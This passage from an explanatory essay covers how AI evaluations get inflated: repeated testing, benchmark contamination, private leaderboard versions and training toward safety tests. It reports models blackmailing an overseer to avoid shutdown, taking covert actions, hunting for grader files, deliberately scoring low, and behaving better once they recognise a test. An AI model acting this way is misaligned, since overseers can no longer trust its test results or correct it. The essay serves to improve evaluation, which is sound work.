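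Larger studies found much less inflation from repeated testing. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models kept almost the same order, and newer models, which had benefited from more years of tuning, lost less accuracy than older ones, which suggests that overfitting caused little of the drop. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one.

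Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They checked this by making three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures. The sets differed in how many people had matched each picture to its label. Average accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest set. They couldn't rule out that reuse had raised every model's score by about the same amount.

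Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it splits each test at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the other part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of entries. Even among the best entries, any overfitting usually added less than 1 point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small tests or a split that wasn't really random. One had only 90 public items, and another had about 4,000 items that came from seven people.

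Several things may limit how much repeated testing inflates a score. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers mostly react to clear improvements, so they follow something like the Ladder without knowing it. Competing models also make many of the same mistakes, which limits the gain from choosing among them. Bertran and colleagues argue that most successful methods consist of a few familiar choices. They found that a fresh AI agent could largely match a tuned model after reading a description of only 32 tokens, which is too short to include much about the quirks of the test.

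Small safety tests may be less robust. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 items to protect against this kind of overfitting. The safeguard test here has 400, so its standard error is five times as large as that of a 10,000-item test. The true error may be larger still, because evaluators often write many items from one template. If the 400 requests come from 20 templates, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises from 1.5 points to 3.3. The Kaggle test based on seven people had the same problem.

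The reassuring studies also mostly show that reusing a test preserves rankings. That is enough for a company choosing between two image models, because a 3-point shift that affects both doesn't change which one scores higher. But a regulator that requires a 90% refusal rate needs the score itself to be accurate. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test, the rankings were almost unchanged, but every average score went up.

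Kaggle contestants also have good reason to be careful, because those who overfit to the public part lose on the hidden part. A developer has no such reason if the evaluator's score is the final check before release. To change the incentive for their AI agents, Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result on that data was more than 10% better than on fresh data. These agents could read the items, so the result is stronger evidence about sharing everything than about repeated scores, but the same agents had behaved well under neutral instructions.

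Kaggle contestants together made thousands of attempts, but a developer may get only three or four before a release. With so few attempts, even a determined developer can't gain much from total scores alone. The studies suggest that a second or third attempt by a developer repairing its model in good faith will do little harm, but they don't justify allowing unlimited attempts on a small test.

### Setting an attempt budget

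The evaluator should first choose the true pass rate it wants to establish, then decide what to tell the developer after each attempt. The easiest rule to analyse is to report only "pass" or "fail" and to stop at the first pass. Until then, the developer has received nothing but fails, so the sequence of versions it submits is effectively fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues use the same idea in SparseValidate, a method for answering yes-or-no questions about the held-out set that limits both the total number of questions and the number of yes answers.

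With this rule, the chance that an inadequate model passes by luck is at most the chance on one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts. An evaluator that accepts a 5% risk overall and allows ten attempts must therefore keep the risk on each attempt to 0.5%, which it can do by raising the pass mark. If the true refusal rate has to be above 90%, and the items are independent, the pass marks are roughly as follows:

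| Attempts allowed | Pass mark with 400 items | Pass mark with 1,600 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 93.2% | 91.6% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 91.9% |
| 27 | 94.4% | 92.2% |

Allowing extra attempts has surprisingly little downside under this rule, but it does make good models more likely to fail a given run. A model that truly refuses 95% of harmful requests would clear the mark for one attempt about 99% of the time. On any single run, it would clear the mark for 27 attempts only about 72% of the time. Making the test larger helps more than allowing fewer attempts, though how many items to hold back also depends on what they cost to write.

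Three attempts seem reasonable for most releases: one for the first candidate, one after repairs, and one in reserve. The developer will want more detail than "fail", which it should get from the practice set. If the evaluator shows the developer transcripts from the held-out set, or describes the failures in detail, the table no longer applies and the evaluator should replace those items. If the evaluator reports total scores, it should keep some items unused for a final run, as Kaggle does.

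The evaluator should count attempts by developer, not by model name. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that when Kaggle contestants open several accounts, the Ladder needs a number of items proportional to the number of accounts. A company that enters a "mini", a "pro" and an "experimental" version of the same model effectively has three accounts.

A run that crashes because of a missing file needn't count toward the attempt budget as long as the developer learns nothing about the result, but a run the developer cancels after seeing half of the scores should count in full. The budget can't work if the developer has the test items or can recover them from its server logs, since it can then score as many versions as it likes without telling anyone.

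If a model uses all its allowed attempts without passing, the evaluator needs new test items before testing it again. The evaluator should also publish the number of attempts next to the score, because 93% on the first attempt is better evidence than 93% on the tenth.

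## What capability benchmarks show about contamination and private access

A developer that has the test items can do much more than one that sees only its scores and has to guess what the test contains. The best evidence of how much more comes from public tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Developers advertise high scores on these tests, so researchers have mostly looked for inflated scores.

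### Three reasons for a higher score

Suppose a model scores 60% on a test, its developer then obtains the test items, and the next version scores 80%. Some of the 20-point gain may come from memorised answers. Some may come from practice on the same type of task, such as learning to choose among four options or to give answers in the form the scoring program expects. Any remaining gain is real improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure.

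To isolate memorisation, an evaluator needs fresh items that match the old ones in style and difficulty. If the old version gets 60% on both sets, and the new version gets 80% on the old items but 72% on the fresh ones, memorised items account for 8 points. Practice helps on fresh items too, so this comparison can't separate practice from real improvement. For that, the evaluator can train both versions on the same large set of similar exercises and test them again on the fresh items. If the old version then scores 69% and the new one 73%, only 4 points of the original gain were real improvement, and the other 8 came from practice. (This assumes that both versions did enough exercises to use up the benefit.)

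### Memorised items

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and for several years it was one of the standard tests for language models. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created a new version called GSM1k. Annotators working for Scale AI, a data company, looked at three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After these checks and a final selection to match the numerical size of GSM8K's answers, 1,205 of the 2,108 problems remained.

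Comparing scores on GSM8K with scores on a new copy can reveal contamination only if the two sets are equally hard. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one new problem picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained before GSM8K was released also scored about the same on both sets.

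Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8 points lower, and chance would explain a drop of only a point or two. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had memorised some of that text, although the relationship was loose (r² = 0.36). Even models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

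The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, lost little or nothing. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been so good at arithmetic that seeing the problems beforehand made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. If they are right, the lack of a gap doesn't prove that a model never saw the test, since a model that can solve 95% of fresh problems can gain at most 5 points from memory.

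Memorized answers can raise a model's score more on a harder test. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks, each built from an already resolved bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and passes if its own fix satisfies hidden checks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

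One reason is that models had seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official repair exactly after seeing a single line of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another repair word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and repair from its ID number alone. GPT-5 had the official answers during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed them.

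The other reason is that many of the hidden checks were faulty. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some checks required a particular function name that wasn't in the bug report, and others tested for fixes to different bugs. A model that solved every task except the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

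Memory is especially useful on faulty tasks, because a model that remembers the original repair can meet unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden checks required a setting called "edit_only", and the model recalled in its written reasoning when the release notes said the setting was introduced. It could have learned this from the software's public history without seeing the test.

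OpenAI says that models do better on tasks they have seen but does not say how much better. The 31 tasks make up 6% of the benchmark, so if models solved all of them from memory, those tasks alone added about 6 points to the score. The best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and how much of that rise came from better programming is unknown. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete repair.

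### Practice on the same type of task

A developer can raise a score substantially without its model ever seeing a test item. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 language models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, when developers had begun to mention mixing question-and-answer material into the main body of training data. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

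A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in training, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C passes the threshold c, then rises at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

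The researchers then trained every model on the same exercises, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards θ was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved far more than the newer ones, and some that had scored no better than chance gained more than 10 points. When the researchers trained only some of the older models on the exercises, a gap much like the original one appeared, and training both groups on further exercises closed it.

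These results could still be due to memorised questions, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned to two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Evaluators usually score these by the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no apparent advantage in that form, but they did when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. A model that had memorised the questions should have done better in both forms, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice in general.

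Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such training as cheating, and it's hard to see how a developer could avoid it altogether. Most people would agree that skill with the multiple-choice format is not knowledge. The case is less clear in mathematics, because a model trained on 600,000 problems may simply be better at mathematics. The newer models had no special advantage left after equal practice, but the 19 points may still be useful to someone who wants arithmetic done.

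A safety evaluator that shares a practice set should expect the same effect. Held-out scenarios of the same type won't reveal it, so the evaluator also needs scenarios of a different type.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions that could leak, because visitors to the site write their own prompts. Two anonymous models answer each prompt, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each chatbot a strength π and puts the chance that chatbot i beats chatbot j at π_i/(π_i + π_j). On the site's scale, a chatbot with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one with an 11-point lead should win just under 52%.

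*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested unpublished versions of their models on LMArena's leaderboard under invented names and then published only the one they preferred. It counted 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. It found none from universities and concluded that LMArena had told only certain companies about the option. LMArena disagreed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that the policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. LMArena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, which employs most of the paper's authors and has its own models competing on the leaderboard.

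The two sides also disagreed about how much a company gains by choosing among private scores. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and reported about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage but about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the gain depended on how much the simulated versions varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena's argument is stronger on this point because the paper's own figures are inconsistent.

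Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the difference was noise, because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, but with margins that wide, the best of 27 equally good versions would gain roughly 20 points by luck. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of that difference may be real, and LMArena sees nothing wrong with a company finding and releasing its better version.

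New votes gradually remove the luck from a model's score, because they don't depend on which version scored well before. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, therefore labels a privately tested model's score preliminary until enough new votes have come in after its release. Companies may still test several versions and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had wanted a fixed limit, such as three versions at a time, and publication of every score.

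New votes don't remove the benefit of having seen the prompts, however, because some prompts are repeated. Of those sent in December 2024, 7.3% turned up again word for word in January. A company that runs its own models for the site receives every prompt that visitors send them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. LMArena complained that the paper put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%, but the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% brings the total to 38.5%.

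Singh and colleagues measured the effect of Chatbot Arena data by training one small model three times, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from the site. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site's users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The three models won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time against a fixed opponent. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the large gain on ArenaHard came with no gain in general knowledge.

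LMArena objected that ArenaHard differs from Chatbot Arena because its prompts are fixed and no people vote. Singh and colleagues had already reported that results on the two correlate at 98.6%, but that correlation comes from models not trained for this experiment. It might not hold for a model that has learned to produce answers that an AI judge rates highly. The flat MMLU scores are also weak evidence, because training on conversations could make a model much better at conversation without improving its knowledge of history or chemistry. The experiment shows that the data raises scores on similar prompts, but not how much of the gain reflects general improvement rather than practice on that kind of prompt.

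Meta's Llama 4 gives a clearer example of teaching to the test. The version of its Maverick model that competed on the site differed from the one the public could download. The site's operators said in a statement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the customised version fell from second place to fifth when the site corrected for style, such as length and formatting. New votes would not have revealed the effect of style, because the new voters liked the same style. The site now requires a company that previews a model there to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

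### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is closer to the arrangement that safety evaluators have to consider, because one developer had most of the test problems and its competitors had none. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, paid mathematicians to write problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions, apart from a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

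Epoch AI also needed permission to say that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only around the time OpenAI presented its o3 model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, o3 solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding, but didn't disclose until later who owned the problems or could read them. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known that an AI company was paying for their work. The contract would have allowed Epoch AI to tell them this, and Epoch AI has since said that it should have.

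A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the FrontierMath problems. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI employees had publicly called the benchmark "strongly held out", which matched Epoch's own understanding. But OpenAI could have benefited from the problems without training on them. Singh and colleagues point out that a company can use the mix of prompts on Chatbot Arena to decide which training data to favour.

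The held-out set was weaker than the name suggests, because OpenAI was to receive the 50 problems and only the solutions would stay with Epoch AI. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that a proper test would use problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection was reasonable, since a well-funded company can hire mathematicians to solve 50 problems. When Epoch AI later added a harder group, Tier 4, it kept 20 of the 48 problems private, along with their solutions.

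Epoch AI has since published separate results for the two parts in *FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5 Pro, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5.2 Pro, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Model | Problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (at least once in two runs) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 | 10 of 20 |
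| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 | 11 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4, all three models scored higher on problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but Epoch AI reports that neither this difference nor the model's Tier 4 difference is statistically significant.

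These null results count against the suspicion that OpenAI's scores came mainly from its access, but they can't rule out a moderate benefit. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points either way, so the true benefit could be nothing or more than 20 points. In Tier 4, the held-out problems are probably easier, which could hide a benefit from access to the others. If the two parts were equally hard, a difference as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Results from Google's and Anthropic's models on the same two parts would help show whether the held-out problems are easier, because neither company had any of the problems.

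Factors other than access also affected the scores. OpenAI tested o3 itself, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's results may differ from Epoch AI's because OpenAI used better software around the model, more computation or an earlier set of 180 problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026 because of errors. All the comparisons in the table predate the correction. The errors also weaken the case for sharing test items so that the developer can check them. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions for well over a year before the correction, and although it may have reported some errors, many remained.

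### When the developer wants a low score

In all these cases the developer wanted a high score. None of these studies examined whether a developer with the test items could use them to lower its score, as it may want to in a test of hacking or biological weapons skills.

Faulty test items can make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete programming tasks alone as a key part of one risk level in the company's safety framework. Hidden checks that reject correct code could therefore help keep a model's rating below that level.

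Lack of practice can also hide a model's ability. The older models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment looked much weaker than the newer ones until they were trained on the same exercises. A developer that knows the format of a test for hazardous knowledge could keep similar exercises out of its training data while leaving the knowledge in. The model would then score low, but a criminal who trained it a little further might get much more of that knowledge out of it. Held-out items in the same format wouldn't reveal this, because the model would be equally unpractised on them.

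The evaluator can respond by training the model on similar exercises before running the test. This requires permission to train the model further, which many evaluators don't get, and suitable exercises, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn may be expensive or unavailable. The evaluator also has to be careful about what it concludes, because a few hundred exercises that teach a model to answer in the right format reveal an ability it already had, while several hundred thousand might create one.

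If a developer has instead trained its model to fail the tasks it was shown, fresh tasks can again help reveal this, because the model will do better on them. GPT-5.2 Pro's Tier 4 results show this pattern, but OpenAI had no reason to want a low score in mathematics, and the held-out problems were probably easier. An evaluator that finds the same pattern in a test of hacking skills should first check whether the seen and unseen tasks are equally hard, and then ask the developer about its training.

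## What happens when models are trained toward safety tests

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on a set of tests somebody built. If the developer trained toward those tests, the better score may be much weaker evidence that the model is safer. Outside researchers mostly had to infer what developers had done with mathematics and programming benchmarks. The evidence on safety tests is more direct, because Anthropic and OpenAI have trained their own models toward such tests and then checked how the models behaved outside them.

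### Anthropic's lookalike scenarios

In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which a model works for a fictional company. The model learns from the company's emails that it is about to be shut down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs. Two related tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave.

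*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same research, describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away. The company first had Claude write tens of thousands of new scenarios. These had the same structure as the honeypots, in which a model gets a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, but none was a copy of a test item. A developer's staff could do the same after reading an evaluator's practice set.

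The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model faced one of these scenarios and behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. The training worked much better when the model in the transcripts also explained which values were at stake. In a third kind of training material, which didn't resemble the test at all, a person faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice.

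| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour, average of the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Lookalike scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Lookalike scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two kinds of training did equally well on the honeypots. Anthropic also ran a separate check, in which an AI auditor held long simulated conversations with the model on many subjects and scored its behaviour. Training on the lookalikes did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits. The model trained on advice did better in them than the models trained on either set of lookalikes, although it was trained on far less material.

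An ordinary held-out set would probably not have revealed this difference, because its honeypots would have had the same structure as the lookalikes. Anthropic saw the difference only because the audits were a different kind of test.

The advice worked because of the reasons in it. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs, hardly better than with no training. Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters behaving admirably. That experiment had a different starting point, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19% even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

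Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained with the lookalikes. Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months later and had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence than this comparison.

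The experiments also call for some caution. The researchers compared many versions of their training data on the honeypots, so the best scores are probably partly due to luck. Anthropic ran the audits itself, and they cover a limited range of faults. Still, its report that the lookalikes didn't work is more credible because the company had good reason to hope they would.

Anthropic wrote the advice, its best training material, from its own constitution, without using the honeypots as a template. To do this, it needed to know that its model committed blackmail and in what sort of situation. This matters to evaluators because a developer that asks for several hundred scenarios to train on may be asking for the less effective material.

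### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research tried a broader approach in *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025). Scheming means secretly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. It is hard to observe directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against covert action before acting.

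They then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, chosen to be unlike the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is a much better result than Anthropic got from its lookalikes, and it fits the rest of Anthropic's findings, because these models had also learned principles and reasons.

But the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was testing their alignment. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by the head of Apollo Research (Hobbhahn, 2025), reports that covert harmful behaviour becomes more common when researchers remove this recognition and rarer when they add it. The held-out environments differed from the training material, but the models could still recognise them as tests, so the OpenAI and Apollo researchers couldn't rule out that this recognition caused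 part of the fall from 13% to 0.4%.

Models may also learn this skill outside safety training. Hobbhahn reports that awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward. Training with automatic graders can reinforce attention to the graders themselves, whatever the subject of the task.

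### When the model recognises the test

A little arithmetic shows how much damage recognition can do. Suppose a model cheats in a share u of tasks when it doesn't recognise a test and in a share v when it does, and that it recognises a share a of the evaluator's scenarios. The evaluator then measures

measured rate = u(1 − a) + va

Suppose a model cheats in 10% of ordinary office work but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 60 of an evaluator's 300 office scenarios, it will cheat in about 24 of the other 240, and the evaluator will measure a rate of 8%. If the developer then trains it on similar scenarios and it learns to recognise 270 of the 300, it will cheat in about three of the other 30. The measured rate will drop to 1%, while the actual rate stays at 10% in customers' work.

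The evaluator could discard every run in which the model mentions being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company's report on that model's tests, notes that this works only if the model mentions being tested whenever it recognises a test. If it doesn't mention this in half of the 270 scenarios it recognises, 165 runs remain, and the model cheats in three of them, or 1.8%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most openly downloadable models hardly ever mention being tested in honeypots like Anthropic's, so this remedy would remove very few of their runs.

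Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest real case. It remarked on being tested more often as training progressed, and the internal signals that Anthropic associates with artificial scenarios became stronger. It rarely did anything harmful when it made such a remark. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model "would generally behave unusually well" after spotting a test. Anthropic therefore warned that its tests might understate the harm the model would do in realistic conditions.

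Anthropic decided not to publish full results from the honeypots for Haiku 4.5, the other model trained on the lookalikes. In a system card passage quoted on Willison's blog, the company explains that Haiku 4.5 often remarked in all three scenarios that it was being tested. Anthropic suspected that the model recognised the tests even when it didn't comment, because the suite consisted of variants of the same three stories. The company now reports a perfect score on the blackmail test for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, but that is less impressive given that it didn't trust the suite for Haiku 4.5.

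The evidence is mixed on whether the lookalikes caused this. Anthropic thinks that Sonnet 4.5 could already recognise tests near the start of the later stages of its training, and that the training made the recognition more prominent. The problem continued after the company stopped using the lookalikes. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

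cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gathers figures for the newest models from their system cards. Anthropic has an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity during an audit, and a second AI judges whether awareness of a test shaped one of the model's choices. The judge found this in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The awareness is clearly growing without the lookalikes, and a developer that never saw an evaluator's items would have the same trouble. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changed what Mythos 5.2 did. This is a fair complaint, because a reader can't correct a score for awareness without knowing which way it pushed.

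Two observations suggest that Sonnet 4.5 had become somewhat safer, but that the tests exaggerated by how much. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved on test items it had no way of telling apart from real user requests. Anthropic adds that Sonnet 4.5 behaved more consistently than earlier models when the auditor reran a conversation with different wording.

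A small experiment with a newer model suggests what such exaggeration can look like. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on honeypots, which tempt a model to take forbidden shortcuts. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it was about as dishonest as Opus 5.5 outside recognisable honeypots. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It doesn't show that Anthropic had trained Fable 5.2 on such honeypots.

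### Revealing what a test is for

In the examples so far, recognizing a test has made models look better than they are. OpenAI found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which looked at what models decide to do when they come across a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle during a long task. It compared six models' decisions in tests with their decisions in similar situations in actual use, and all six did worse in the tests.

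The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, a model that finds a locked folder might think it is being tested on resourcefulness and look for a way in, when the evaluator wanted to see whether it would leave the folder locked. On a real task, the same model might ask for permission.

Hsu and Arnesen checked this explanation by changing what they told the models. Saying only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference to the scores. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one shifted the scores substantially in opposite directions. Telling the models what the test was for therefore mattered much more than telling them it was a test.

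This may also explain another of peralice's results, which at first seems to contradict OpenAI's. In one honeypot, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely reacted, going from 57% to 53%. The added line does more than announce a test, since it says that behaviour is what counts. (peralice tried only this line, chosen as the most telling of several changes from an earlier post, so other wordings might do less.)

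Models from other developers also react to what they think a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted the remarks that Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, made about being tested. When the model thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it thought the user was testing its limits. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, by Abdelnabi and Salem, likewise found that awareness of a test can make a model more likely to pass it, or more likely to comply with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model will always look safer when it recognises a test.

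These results matter for what an evaluator tells the developer. A developer that knows the 300 office scenarios test whether a model respects restrictions can raise its model's score without seeing any of them. It can add a line about restrictions to the model's standing instructions, or train the model to treat every obstacle as a test of caution. If the model then respects restrictions in real work too, everyone benefits. But the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied already did better in real work than in the tests, so a developer could raise such a model's score a lot without changing anything for its users.

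The developer's staff should still be told the purpose of the test, because they need to know what the score means and outsiders can't judge a test whose purpose is secret. The problem arises when the purpose reaches the model, and published descriptions of tests tend to end up in training data. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes that developers filter details of particular tests and oversight methods out of that data. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists the same kind of measure among its remedies. Cam concedes that the case for filtering rests mostly on intuition and conceptual argument so far. Filtering also can't stop a capable model from working out the purpose of an obvious honeypot.

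Evaluators can make their scenarios harder to recognize as tests by building them from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes past conversations with users, removes identifying details, and checks how a new model would respond. The model then has much less reason to suspect a test or guess its purpose. But the developer holds these conversations, so an outside evaluator who relies on them gets more realistic test items, all of which the developer has already seen.

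### Old attacks and new ones

Safeguard tests are also limited because real attackers adapt to the safeguards. A set of 300 misuse attempts contains only attacks that somebody thought of before the test. Once a developer has trained its model to resist all 300, the developer knows that those attacks no longer work, but attackers will have moved on to others.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 public safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 170 test only for risks their makers defined in advance, often with a fixed list of prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, and just two look for risks nobody had foreseen. Yu and colleagues warn that systems tuned to the expected risks often remain vulnerable to others. They also object that most of the benchmarks report only the share of items passed, as though it were the probability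 of harm.

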